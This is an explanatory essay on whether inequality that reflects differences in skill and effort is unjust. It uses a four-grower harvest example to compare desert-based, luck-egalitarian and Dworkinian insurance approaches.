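# Whether inequality is ethically objectionable when it reflects differences in skill and effort

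## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Some people have more than others because they are better at their work or do more of it. A surgeon earns more than a hospital porter, and a porter who takes double shifts earns more than one who doesn't. Whether such inequality is ethically objectionable is a question of distributive justice, the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with who ought to have how much of a society's income, wealth and other goods.

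Aristotle thought it obvious that a just distribution follows merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) illustrates his view with an example in which two people have equal merit and a third has twice as much, so a just division of 100 units of some good is 25, 25 and 50. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later work, was far less comfortable with rewards for ability. He compared the family and natural abilities that people start life with to the results of a social lottery and a natural one. He argued that nobody deserves a lottery result, so nobody can appeal to desert to justify a starting position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains. Both views have some appeal, and much of the modern debate comes from trying to accommodate both.

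### Four growers and one harvest

Suppose four growers bring in a harvest of 1,400 baskets and have to divide it, having made no agreement about shares beforehand. Ana, who was born with a gift for the work, picks 20 baskets an hour for 20 hours. Ben picks 10 an hour for 20 hours. Cleo also picks 10 an hour, but works 40 hours. Dev works 20 hours and picks as fast as Ana, but only because his parents bought him training that doubled his speed.

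| Grower | Baskets an hour | Hours | Baskets picked | What explains the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 400 | Inborn gift |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 200 | Ordinary speed, ordinary hours |
| Cleo | 10 | 40 | 400 | Twice the hours |
| Dev | 20 | 20 | 400 | Training his parents bought |

An equal split gives each grower 350 baskets. Ana, Cleo and Dev each get 50 fewer than they picked, and Ben gets 150 more. Although everyone gets the same number of baskets, Cleo gets 8.75 for each hour she worked, while the other three get 17.5. If each grower instead keeps what they picked, Ben gets half as much as each of the others.

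The numbers let us look at one difference at a time. Ana and Ben work the same hours and differ only in natural talent. Cleo and Ben work at the same speed and differ only in hours. Ana and Dev differ only in where their speed came from. Ana and Cleo bring in the same amount, Ana through talent and Cleo through longer hours. The case leaves out much that matters in real economies, such as need, prices and unpleasant work. In it, every hour is equally hard and every basket is equally valuable.

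### Unjust in itself, or bad for its effects

Suppose everyone keeps what they picked, and somebody objects that Ben has too little compared with the rest. The objection might be that the gap itself is unjust, or that it will lead to something bad. For example, Ben may come to depend on the others, or they may start to look down on him.

In *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes objections to inequality's effects from objections to inequality itself. Inequality can produce conflict or envy, or put some people in the power of others, and a person who objects to it only on those grounds values equality as a means. To test for the second kind of objection, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other's existence. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The unequal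 version has the higher average, 150, and its inequality cannot cause envy or domination between the halves because neither is aware of the other. Anyone who still thinks this version is worse because of its inequality must think that inequality is bad in itself.

Parfit also separates "bad" from "unjust". On what he calls the telic view, inequality makes an outcome worse, even when nobody could have prevented it. On the deontic view, the objection is to injustice, which involves wrongdoing, so the complaint is about how the inequality came about. Parfit's test case is inborn talent. Someone with a purely deontic view sees nothing to regret in the mere fact that genes have made Ana faster than Ben, unless it has bad effects. But they can object that people respond to that fact unjustly, for instance by handing out baskets in proportion to speed.

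The harvest example raises the question of desert, but Parfit sets it aside by stipulating that nobody in his examples deserves to be better off than anybody else. That is a sensible way to study equality, but it means we can use his distinctions to identify what kind of objection someone is making, not to decide whether an appeal to skill or effort can answer it.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon comes closer to that problem in *When Does Equality Matter?*. Several of his objections concern effects: large gaps in wealth can humiliate people at the bottom, give the rich control over the lives of others, and undermine the fairness of markets and elections. Others concern how an inequality arises. He suggests that if business partners have invested the same money and time, a fair scheme would plausibly give them equal shares of the profit. One might think of a whole society as such a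 partnership, although Scanlon grants that the assumption of equal investment is then controversial. That assumption already fails for the four growers, since Cleo put in twice the time. In *The diversity of objections to inequality* (2009), Scanlon reports that most of his reasons for favouring equality go back to values other than equality itself.

Cleo's extra twenty hours are relevant to the complaint that her larger share is unjust, though they may not settle it. They don't address the complaint that a rich grower can push a poor one around, because the rich grower has the same power whether he worked for the money or found it.

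### What a claim of desert contains

The most familiar defence of a larger share is that the person deserves it. Philosophers usually have a fairly definite structure in mind when they use the word, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is the one who deserves, M is the treatment S deserves, and B is the desert basis, the feature of S that makes the treatment fitting.

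Much of the modern discussion goes back to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" first appeared in 1963. His examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* collects, fit the formula easily. A student may deserve a high grade for a good paper, an athlete a prize for excelling in a competition, and a researcher gratitude for perfecting a serum that prevents disease. People can also deserve something bad, as when a criminal deserves a community's contempt. Desert need not rest on achievement, since the victim of an industrial accident may deserve compensation from a negligent employer.

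Most disputes about desert start with its basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desert describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to the firm and needs more money because of illness in the family. People may agree that this employee deserves a raise and still disagree about why. The same disagreement can go unnoticed in the harvest example. Nearly anyone who believes in desert will say that Cleo deserves more than Ben, but one person may be thinking of her 40 hours and another of her 400 baskets. Their disagreement becomes clear when they consider Ana, who harvested as many baskets as Cleo in fewer hours.

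Feinberg doubted that anyone could list the conditions for desert in the abstract, because the basis varies with the treatment. People deserve grades and compensation, for example, for different reasons. One fairly uncontroversial constraint is that the basis must be a fact about the person who deserves, but this doesn't exclude much. If punishing an innocent man would have good consequences, that is a fact about him, yet he plainly does not deserve punishment. Some philosophers, including Rawls, have also required that people be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. This requirement gives the right answer about the innocent man but seems to exclude too much. Diners who fall ill after a restaurant serves them spoiled fish appear to deserve compensation, though they are not responsible for having eaten it. So a defender of Ana can say that responsibility is not always necessary for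 desert, and a critic can reply that rewards differ from compensation. Who is right matters a good deal for Ana's case, since she is not responsible for her gift.

Feinberg held that if a person deserves something, that is always a reason to give it to them, but that other reasons sometimes outweigh it. Grant Babcock quotes the passage in an essay for Libertarianism.org.

One of those other reasons may be that somebody else is entitled to the thing. An entitlement comes from rules, rights or agreements, and can be entirely different from what a person deserves. For example, a wealthy grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a grandchild who is vicious, already rich, and has never treated him with respect. His other grandchild is virtuous, poor, and has always cared for him. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to all of the money without deserving it, even though the virtuous one may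 well deserve some.

If the growers had agreed in advance that each would keep what he or she picked, Ana would be entitled to her 400 baskets, and nobody would have to settle whether she deserved them. But one could still ask whether the agreement was fair to Ben. Scanlon distinguishes these two standpoints. Redistribution looks like taking what belongs to people when judged from inside a set of institutions, but one can also step outside and ask whether institutions that produce such holdings are justifiable at all. People who believe justice consists in getting what one deserves want to change the rules so that everyone is entitled to what they deserve. Libertarians think free consent to the rules is enough and deny that there is any deeper standard for the rules to meet.

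### Talent, skill, effort and contribution

Everyday speech doesn't distinguish "talented" from "skilled", and philosophers often haven't either. A talent is an inborn capacity that makes a skill easier to acquire or use, while a skill is a developed ability that also takes training and practice. In *The Nature and Value of Talent*, Catherine Robb (2017) complains that writers use "talent", "ability" and "endowment" interchangeably. She defines a talent similarly, as a high potential for a particular skill, which shows in how excellently a person acquires that skill.

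Carlotta Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, gives the example of the Baroque painter Artemisia Gentileschi. She inherited a knack for painting from her father, Orazio, but it took years of training, first under him and later at an academy in Florence, to make her one of the most skilled painters of her age. Her case combines Ana's and Dev's. It would be hard to say how much of a finished painting came from her inherited talent, from her father's teaching, or from her own long hours of work.

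The harvest example assumes that Ana and Dev have the same skill, but hers comes from natural talent and his from social advantages. It is an open question whether this difference should matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy, people who want rewards to follow merit are committed to cancelling out social advantages like Dev's by giving everyone an equal start, but they disagree about natural advantages like Ana's. Yet Ana did no more to get her natural talent than Dev did to be born to parents who gave him his advantages.

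Effort is how much and how hard a person works, regardless of what the work produces. Contribution is the value the work adds for others. In the growers example, effort is measured in hours and contribution in baskets, though real workplaces are less simple. A more skilled worker can also contribute less than a less skilled one. The same entry describes two applicants for a job at a widget factory, Daryl and John. Daryl is more skilled, faster and more careful, but he would produce fewer widgets an hour than John because the factory is full of racists who dislike his race.

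Even when a product is easy to count, it may be hard to decide who deserves credit for it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Boylan, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person receives a puzzle that is already 80 percent complete and finishes it. Another starts from nothing and completes 80 percent. A common view gives the credit to the person who finished, though that person did only a quarter as much of the puzzle as the other and had no part in the work already done when it arrived. Dev's 400 baskets raise a similar doubt.

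### Brute luck and option luck

"Luck" can mean different things when we say that Ana is lucky and Ben unlucky. Most later writers use a distinction drawn by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose definitions Knight (2013) sets out in *Luck Egalitarianism*. Option luck is a matter of "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have seen the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how risks turn out when they are not gambles of that kind. Buying shares that then rise is good option luck, and being hit by a meteorite is bad brute luck.

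Insurance can turn brute luck into the result of a gamble. Going blind from a genetic condition is bad brute luck. But if a person turned down suitable insurance at a reasonable price, then being poorer than others after going blind is at least partly the result of that gamble. Ben had no such choice, because nobody can buy insurance before birth against being born without a talent. His lack of talent is brute luck, and so are Ana's talent and Dev's parents.

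Many cases mix choice and luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice and luck describes a farmer who must choose between a 75 percent chance of losing a crop to cold and a 70 percent chance of losing it to flooding. The farmer can avoid either risk but can do very little to reduce the overall chance of losing the crop, so a loss is mostly bad brute luck whichever option the farmer chooses.

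Cleo worked longer and picked more. She took no gamble, so her extra hours are not luck of either sort, at least if she was free to stop when Ben did. Knight uses longer hours to illustrate a wider contrast between people's choices and their circumstances, which are the factors behind their positions that they are not responsible for.

This contrast is about responsibility, which differs from desert. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death but does not deserve it. So one can hold that Cleo may keep the gains from her choice without holding that she deserves them.

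### Which departures from an equal split are fair?

Starting from 350 baskets each, which growers, if any, may fairly have more? Philosophers have given four families of answers.

Desertists say that a larger share is just when the person deserves it, but they disagree about whether a grower deserves more for hours, skill or baskets. Luck egalitarians say that Cleo's choice to work longer may justify a larger share, while an inborn gift or a parent's money may not. Other philosophers, a more varied group, argue that a larger share can be fair even if nobody deserves it, for example because it came about through free exchange or because it leaves the worst-off grower better off than an equal split would. Relational egalitarians, who care first about whether people stand as equals, object even to a deserved gap if it lets some growers dominate or look down on the others.

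## The view that rewards for skill and effort are deserved

Desertists reject the equal split of 350 baskets each because Ben picked 200 and Ana picked 400. They hold that a just division treats two people alike only if they are equally deserving. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who expressed it mathematically.

### Proportional equality

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines a just distribution as an equality of ratios. It involves at least two people and two shares, and it is just when the shares stand in the same ratio as the people's merits. In the earlier division of 100 units into 25, 25 and 50, everyone gets the same amount per unit of merit. In this sense, an unequal division can still treat people equally. Aristotle adds that quarrels break out when equals get unequal shares or when unequals get equal ones.

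The formula doesn't specify what merit is, and Aristotle observes that people disagreed about it. Supporters of democracy meant the status of a free person, supporters of oligarchy meant wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy meant excellence. An oligarch could therefore satisfy the formula by dividing the harvest in proportion to the growers' wealth. In a passage from the *Politics* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy, Aristotle suggests looking at the nature of the good being distributed. The better flute should go to the better player, regardless of family. Modern desertists need a similar link between work and income.

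### Is extra income a fitting reward?

Feinberg thought that when a person deserves something, it is in some sense fitting for them to have it, as prison is a fitting response to a crime and a medal is not. He was unsure how anyone could verify such judgements, and he compared them to the judgement that crimson and orange clash. The comparison is apt in one respect, since hardly anyone needs an argument to see that a medal is the wrong response to a crime. But if the comparison holds, there may be little to say to someone who doesn't see the fit.

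Appeals to fittingness are most convincing when we can tell from the nature of a good on what basis it should be distributed. If we know what a widget-making job involves, we know what makes somebody a good candidate for it. Income is different because people can spend it on almost anything. The nature of money, or of a basket of food, gives us no reason to think that fast pickers in particular should have more of it.

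Feinberg himself didn't think fittingness justified higher pay for better work. Babcock reports that, in an appendix on economic income, he rejected the idea that people deserve income as they deserve a prize or a reward. He allowed only that they deserve it in part as compensation, such as for collecting garbage, which is disagreeable and onerous but has to be done. Because compensation makes up for a burden, it could support extra baskets for Cleo, who gave up twenty more hours than the others, but it gives Ana no claim to more than Ben for the same number of equally hard hours.

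It isn't clear that compensation is a defence of inequality. Mulligan's *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018) is the fullest recent statement of desertism, and he suggests there that paying people for the burdens they bear may be a form of egalitarianism. If justice is about how well people's lives go, the extra money only brings the burdened worker back up to everyone else's level.

Thomas Mulligan, an American philosopher, argues in Aristotle's manner that income is a fitting reward for contribution. Flutes are for playing well, so the best player should have the best flute. Similarly, he argues, economic life is for enriching ourselves collectively, so the riches should go to the people who best serve that end. But the analogy is weak. A better flute helps the better player make better music, whereas a larger share of the baskets can't improve the picking Ana has already finished.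 If the purpose was to enrich the growers as a group, they have achieved it however they share the harvest.

### Respect for people as agents

The American philosopher George Sher, in his book *Desert* (1987), looks for a deeper foundation in respect for persons, using an argument about hiring. An employer who hires by merit considers only how well the applicants can do the job. Sher argues that this treats all of them, including those who lose, as "agents whose purposeful acts can make a difference in the world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An employer who hires a nephew instead makes it pointless for anyone else to have become good at the work.

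This is a persuasive account of who should get a job, but it doesn't settle what the job should pay. A hospital could take every applicant's abilities seriously by choosing its surgeons strictly on merit, and still pay them the same as its porters. The sociologists Adam Swift and Gordon Marshall describe a position that accepts merit as a way of filling jobs, because a society is more productive when people do what they do best, but denies that merit-based pay gives people what they deserve.

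Some of Mulligan's supporting arguments have the same limit. On The Inequality Podcast in 2026, he argued that hiring by merit reduces resentment, because people who lose a job to a better candidate may be sad, but they don't have the grievance they would have if they had lost it to someone hired because of who their father is. He also argued that it gives people second chances, because an employer who looks only at merit will ignore an old prison sentence. Both points seem right, but they would also hold if every job paid the same.

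Sher's argument probably extends to pay to some degree. Cleo chose to pick for twenty hours longer than the others, and those hours brought in 200 baskets. Under an equal split, she gets only 50 of them. Her choice affects the harvest much more than it affects her own life, and it is reasonable to think that this slights her. But her choice would also count if she kept half of the extra baskets. Respect for agency therefore supports some connection between what people do and what they get, but it does not require the two to be proportional.

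Ana is a harder case for the argument, because she and Ben both chose to pick for twenty hours. Sher's defence of merit appeals to the attributes that constitute a person, which include talents as well as skills and preferences. So he can say that ignoring Ana's speed ignores part of who she is. But the argument then appeals to respect for what people are rather than for what they do, and it is less obvious that we show that kind of respect by distributing baskets.

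### Proportion between contribution and reward

In *Principles of Social Justice*, the British political theorist David Miller makes an argument directly about income. He holds that different principles of justice apply to different forms of human association. Where people work together for a common purpose but each for their own benefit, as in most workplaces, they deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute. In a close-knit community such as a family, shares should follow need, and among people considered simply as citizens, shares should be equal. Because desert is only one of these principles, Miller gives meritocracy only "two cheers."

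His answer therefore depends on the growers' relationship to one another, which the example doesn't specify. If they are strangers who began working together to make a living, each should take home what he or she picked, but if they are brothers and sisters feeding one household, it hardly matters who picked what.

In a later essay, *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, Miller argues that desert is not just a disguised appeal to incentives. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had proposed replacing the ordinary notion of desert with one based on incentives. To say that a man deserves a reward for his services would then mean that rewarding him is useful because it encourages him and others to do the same again. Miller replies that we sometimes feel bound to reward a deed that nobody could repeat, and that we don't think people who love their jobs should earn less because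 they would do the work anyway. Suppose Ana would pick just as fast for 200 baskets as for 400. Sidgwick's version gives no reason to pay her the other 200, while a desertist thinks she still deserves them. This is good evidence that we have an idea of desert that is separate from incentives, though that idea could still be mistaken.

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, objects that desert is the wrong basis for dividing a society's income. Claims of desert rest on facts about one person, whereas the justice of that person's share depends on what everyone else has. Miller answers that desert is often comparative. An employee does not deserve some absolute sum for his work, so we have to compare his performance with other people's and look at what they earn. Thomas Hurka's *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) also argues that economic desert is more holistic than the desert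 of the virtuous or the guilty.

Proportional equality already works this way. Ana deserves two-sevenths of the harvest, which is 400 baskets only because the total is 1,400. If a storm ruined half the crop after the picking was done, she would deserve 200. So the objection doesn't defeat desertism, but it does mean that we can't work out what income a worker deserves by examining that worker alone. Miller thinks the main use of desert is to judge institutions. We can ask which practices, such as discrimination in hiring or forms of property that allow monopolies to develop, predictably lead to some people being paid too much or too little.

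Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, questions whether pay is a reward at all. He argues that a wage is first of all what an employer gives in exchange for labour. It may also serve as an incentive or a reward, but we can't simply assume that it is a reward, because that would assume that people can deserve it. We don't usually say that the parties to other exchanges deserve what they get. Someone who pays for seeds at a garden shop is entitled to them, but it would be odd to say that the customer deserves them. If the owner takes the money and keeps the seeds, the broken agreement is enough to explain what is wrong. If a rich customer buys overpriced seeds without caring about the price, the exchange is disproportionate, but it is hard to find an injustice in it. Napoletano thinks that an appeal to workers' dignity explains unfair pay gaps better than an appeal to desert.

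This objection doesn't apply to the growers, because nobody hired them. They produced something together and now have to share it. Mulligan's favourite example is similar. If Anne contributes twice as much as Beth to a community garden, Mulligan argues, she deserves twice as much of the produce. How far this supports unequal wages depends on whether an economy is more like a shared garden or a garden shop, and real economies have features of both. Almost everything people produce depends on the work of others, but nobody gathers the product in one place to divide it, and wages are set in countless separate bargains.

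A desertist can reply, along Miller's lines, that everyone bargains under common rules, and that we can judge those rules by the shares they tend to produce. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the shares should match contributions. Mulligan defends the premise that they should mainly by its intuitive appeal, citing surveys and laboratory experiments. Of the arguments so far, only the one from proportion would justify giving Ana exactly twice as much as Ben, and it relies heavily on our already finding that result fair.

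### Desert as the whole of justice

Miller treats desert as one principle of justice beside equality, need and entitlement, while Mulligan treats it as the only one. The difference matters most for people who contribute little. Suppose there had been a fifth grower, who fell ill on the first day and picked nothing. If the harvest were divided in proportion to contribution, she would get no baskets. Miller can say that her need gives her a claim of justice to some of the harvest. Mulligan would have to find some other basis on which she deserves help or appeal to a value other than justice. In an interview, 3:16's *Meritocracy Rules*, he grants that other moral ideals may have a role in economic distribution, though he thinks justice is by far the most important.

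Mulligan's theory requires equal opportunity as well as reward by merit. He argues that people ought to get what they deserve, and that they can deserve economic rewards only if they had equal opportunity, so we ought to establish equal opportunity. He compares unequal opportunity to a race in which the fastest runner had a head start. The winner was "meritorious, but not deserving." A fair race requires that the runners had a fair chance to become fast, as well as impartial judges at the finishing line.

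Mulligan defends the second step with the case of Daisy and Myrtle, who are competing for a place at Yale. Daisy is the better applicant, but only because her rich parents sent her to an elite school. A desert basis has to be a fact about the deserving person, and Mulligan argues that part of what wins Daisy the place is a fact about her parents. One could object that the merit is Daisy's, whoever paid for it. Mulligan replies with another case, in which Anna slips a mind-control drug into Veronica's drink and Veronica then commits a crime. The crime is Veronica's in a weak sense, but she doesn't deserve punishment for it.

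Daisy isn't much like Veronica, since she presumably had to study at her expensive school. Mulligan can account for this because he treats desert as a matter of degree. Unequal opportunity weakens Daisy's claim without cancelling it, and a person who succeeds after a bad start certainly deserves her success. He needs to say something like this because no society can make opportunities perfectly equal, so on a stricter view nobody would ever deserve anything. But treating desert this way also weakens his three-step argument. If people can be somewhat deserving without equal opportunity, then equal opportunity isn't strictly a condition of desert. His argument then supports only the more modest claim that people deserve their rewards more as their opportunities become more equal, which is still a good reason to equalise them.

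Huub Brouwer, a philosopher who has written with Mulligan, reports in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2025) that defenders of meritocracy generally let people gain from inborn advantages but not from social ones. On that view, Ana may gain from her gift even though it is as unearned as Dev's training. Mulligan justifies the distinction by arguing that inborn traits, unlike bought schooling, are essential to who a person is.

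### Dividing the harvest by desert

If only the growers' contributions matter, each keeps what he or she picked. If equal opportunity matters too, Dev may not deserve all of his baskets. Without the training he would have picked 200, so the other 200 are due to his parents' money. On the strictest view, he deserves none of those 200, and the growers could share them equally, at 50 baskets each.

| Grower | Contribution alone | Dev's extra 200 shared equally | Whole harvest in proportion to contribution without bought training |
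|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 450 | 467 |
| Ben | 200 | 250 | 233 |
| Cleo | 400 | 450 | 467 |
| Dev | 400 | 250 | 233 |

The equal sharing puts Dev level with Ben, who worked the same hours and would have matched his output without the training. But desert explains only why Dev should lose the 200 baskets, not why everyone should then get 50 of them. A strict follower of Aristotle would ignore the training when measuring merit and divide all 1,400 baskets in the ratio 2:1:2:1, which gives the figures in the last column. Mulligan favours proportional division in a related case, where some national income would be left over after everyone had received the value of what they added to output. To justify sharing the 200 baskets equally, the growers need a further principle, such as that people should divide equally whatever nobody deserves. Miller can accept such a principle more easily than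 Mulligan can.

Neither correction gives Ben the chance that Dev had. If the same training would have doubled Ben's speed, he would have picked 400 baskets. This is why Mulligan wants the state to act mainly during childhood, through education and health care, and to interfere much less in adults' lives. Ana still gets far more than Ben for the same twenty hours in every column, and a desertist who measures contribution in baskets has no objection to that.

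### Inheritance and existing inequality

On this view, much existing inequality is objectionable. On The Inequality Podcast, Mulligan describes a man who inherits $10 million, invests it and receives half a million dollars a year. The investment contributes to the economy, but Mulligan says "it's not his contribution," so the man deserves neither the fortune nor the income from it. By contrast, Mulligan argues in his book that a worker who earns $100,000 and invests it also deserves the $4,000 of interest it brings each year, because the capital came from the worker's own contribution.

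Mulligan therefore supports a heavy tax on inheritance. In his 2018 book, he treated 60 percent as the minimum rate, though he thought 100 percent would be inefficient and too great a shock. He also made exceptions for family homes, small family businesses and heirlooms. In 2026 he still called for confiscatory taxes on inheritance and very high top rates of income tax. Miller agrees that heirs don't deserve what they inherit, but observes that the rules can entitle them to it. He counts entitlement as a principle of justice in its own right, so the lack of desert doesn't settle for him, as it does for Mulligan, whether inheritance is just.

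Mulligan said on the podcast that a real meritocracy would still have inequality, and he called this "a good thing." He objects to inequality that doesn't reflect merit. His book reports that the poorer half of Americans received 13 percent of national income, while the richest 0.1 percent received 9 percent. It also gives a typical estimate of the link between parents' and children's earnings, which is about 0.6 in the United States and 0.2 in Canada, Finland and Denmark. On this scale, 1 means that parents' position completely determines their children's, and Mulligan would expect a figure close to 0 in a meritocracy. He treats such numbers as symptoms of injustice because he thinks people differ much less in merit than in income. He said on the podcast that high earners in the United States generally get more than they deserve and low earners less, partly because many top incomes include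 economic rent, meaning payment that doesn't reflect any contribution.

The amount of inequality a desertist should accept therefore depends on who contributes what. People with very different politics have endorsed the principle that income should match contribution. Marx favoured it for the socialist stage of history, before full communism. The American economist Gregory Mankiw has defended it from the right, along with the view that ideal markets pay people roughly what they contribute. If Mulligan is right about top incomes, desert is an argument for heavy redistribution. But if a surgeon contributed fifty times as much as a porter, and both had the same opportunities, the principle would support paying the surgeon fifty times as much.

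## The luck egalitarian view that choice may justify inequality and talent may not

If each grower keeps what they picked, Ana gets twice as much as Ben for the same twenty hours. Luck egalitarians think this is unjust, and their best argument starts from a judgment most desertists accept. Dev picks faster than Ben only because Dev's parents bought him training, and most people think it unfair for Ben to have less for that reason. The obvious explanation is that Ben didn't choose his parents, but he didn't choose his genes either. If being born poor doesn't justify having less, because nobody chooses it, then being born less able doesn't justify it either.

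A desertist can try to explain what is wrong with Dev's advantage in another way. Mulligan's explanation is that Ana's gift is part of who she is, whereas Dev's speed is partly a fact about his parents. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter to Ben, who could do nothing about either. Ben could also have received the training but not Ana's gift. But this affects the remedy more than the complaint, since the growers can share baskets with Ben in both cases. The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen treated the two kinds of advantage alike. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that people who think "initial advantage and inherent capacity" distribute goods unjustly think so because both make a person's fate "depend too much on sheer luck."

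### Ambition and endowment

Rawls also thought natural ability as arbitrary as family background, but his remedy was the difference principle. It requires inequalities of income and wealth to work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. To apply it, we need to know who is worst off, but not why. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, report the common objection that Rawls's theory therefore requires transfers to people who are needy only because they are lazy.

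Dworkin's two papers of 1981 offered egalitarians a way to meet this objection. In the first, *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) observes that making people equal in one respect can make them unequal in another. People with equal incomes, for example, will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives. So an egalitarian has to say which kind of equality matters, and Dworkin argues that it isn't equality of welfare. Knight describes Dworkin's example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates tastes so expensive that he will be less satisfied than others unless he gets more money. Equal welfare seems to require everyone else to pay for those tastes.

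Dworkin's second paper defends equality of resources instead. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, summarises his aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive." People may have more because they saved rather than spent, or chose more profitable work, but not because they were born with more ability.

To make this precise, Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who auction a desert island's resources, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. The result is equal if nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle to his own. Dworkin calls this the envy test, though it concerns preferences rather than feelings. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, points out that once people start producing things, a bundle includes the effort behind the wealth. Nobody can complain about a hard worker's riches unless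 they would want the work along with the riches.

An equal split of the harvest fails this test because Cleo would rather have 350 baskets for 20 hours of work than 350 for 40. Letting everyone keep what they picked also fails, because Ben would rather have Ana's 400 baskets for 20 hours and had no way of getting them.

### Dividing the harvest by hours

The growers worked 100 hours between them and picked 1,400 baskets, or 14 an hour. If choice may affect their shares and talent may not, the natural division is to give each grower 14 baskets for every hour they worked.

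| Grower | Hours | Baskets picked | Share at 14 an hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 400 | 280 | −120 |
| Ben | 20 | 200 | 280 | +80 |
| Cleo | 40 | 400 | 560 | +160 |
| Dev | 20 | 400 | 280 | −120 |

Ana and Dev each give up 120 baskets because neither chose what made them fast. Cleo gets twice as much as anyone else, but Ben can't object that he never had the chance to get 560 baskets, at least if he was free to stay for forty hours as she did.

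However, Cleo's extra hours leave the other growers worse off. If she had stopped after twenty hours, the growers would have picked 1,200 baskets in 80 hours, and each would have received 300. Her extra hours bring in 200 baskets but raise her own share by 260, so Ana, Ben and Dev lose 20 each. That ought to trouble anyone who objects to unchosen disadvantage, because the decision was Cleo's. The growers could instead share the first 1,200 baskets equally and let Cleo keep the other 200, so that she gets 500 and the rest get 300. But then she gets 10 baskets for each extra hour, while Ana would have got 20 for staying on, so talent affects the result again. No division can give everyone the same for an extra hour and also leave the others' shares unchanged, because a faster picker brings in more in that hour.

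The idea that people should bear the consequences of their choices doesn't determine how large those consequences should be. Brouwer and Kloeg say that every luck egalitarian needs a further "principle of stakes" to settle this.

Hours are also an imperfect measure of choice. The imagined fifth grower worked no hours only because she had the brute bad luck to fall ill on the first day. If she would otherwise have worked twenty hours, a luck egalitarian could credit her with them. She, Ana, Ben and Dev would then get 233 baskets each, and Cleo would get 467. A healthy grower who chose not to work that week would have no such claim. Luck egalitarians can thus explain why justice itself requires helping the sick grower.

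### Insuring against a lack of talent

A whole economy can't divide its product by hours worked, because jobs differ too much and nobody can observe how much of a salary comes from talent. Dworkin first considers treating talents as resources and auctioning them along with the land. He rejects the idea, Brown explains, because it leads to what he calls the slavery of the talented. If Adrian is a gifted farmer and Claude is not, other survivors will bid a great deal for the right to Adrian's labour, so Adrian must spend most of his clamshells to buy his own time. If he then writes mediocre poetry, he has paid heavily for free time that Claude got cheaply.

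He turns instead to insurance. Since nobody can buy real insurance against being born without a talent, he asks what cover people would buy if they had equal wealth and an equal risk of lacking the talent to earn at any given level. They would know their own values and attitudes to risk, but not how their talents would turn out. Each would pay a premium to insure a chosen level of income, and anyone who could not earn that much would receive the difference between that level and what they could earn. A government can then estimate what cover people would have bought on average, collect the premiums as taxes and pay the claims as benefits.

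Insuring for the highest income available would cancel the effects of talent, but Dworkin thinks it would be a bad bet. To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben insure before either knows which of them will be the fast picker. Both expect to work twenty hours, and they share the cost of any claim equally. Cover of 400 baskets entitles the slow picker to 200 and costs each of them 100. Cover of 250 entitles the slow picker to 50 and costs each of them 25.

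| Cover | Ana, 20 hours | Ben, 20 hours | Ana, 10 hours | Ben, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 250 baskets | 375 | 225 | 175 | 125 |
| 400 baskets | 300 | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Full cover makes Ana and Ben equal only if both work the full twenty hours. If they both halve their hours, Ana ends up with half as much as Ben, because she owes the same premium however much she picks, while his claim depends on what he could pick in twenty hours. Dworkin's example is a man who buys the highest cover, turns out to have the talents of a film star, and has to go on making films because no other job would pay the premium. Someone who might turn out to be Ana therefore has a reason to buy less cover. But with the smaller policy, Ana still gets 150 baskets more than Ben for the same work.

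Dworkin expects insurers to avoid fixed premiums for this reason and to charge a percentage that rises with actual income, which is his argument for steeply progressive taxes. That makes high cover less dangerous, but it would probably still be expensive, since people may well earn less to reduce their premiums. In 2002, he suggested that prudent people would on average insure for a decent standard of living, but for less than the average income. If he is right, the insurance would guarantee the untalented a minimum income while leaving the talented much of their advantage.

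One objection, found in Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), is that insurance nobody bought can't turn bad brute luck into option luck. That seems correct. The insurance story is more useful for deciding how much the talented owe, because it makes people weigh protection against its cost without knowing whether they will pay or receive.

In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams and Michael Otsuka debate whether equality requires more than this. They discuss people who go blind when the only affordable insurance compensates them in part, so that they still envy the sighted. Otsuka concludes that a resource egalitarian must demand far larger transfers, even to the point of "mutually shared misery," unless other values override equality. Dworkin replies that equality requires people to be equally placed in facing risks, not in how those risks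 turn out. Williams defends him with Parfit's distinction between deontic and telic views. If nobody can cure or relieve some illness, it may be regrettable that only some people have it, but nobody has treated them unjustly. This defence is reasonable where nothing more can be done, but it is less convincing in Ben's case, because Ana could easily hand over another 75 baskets.

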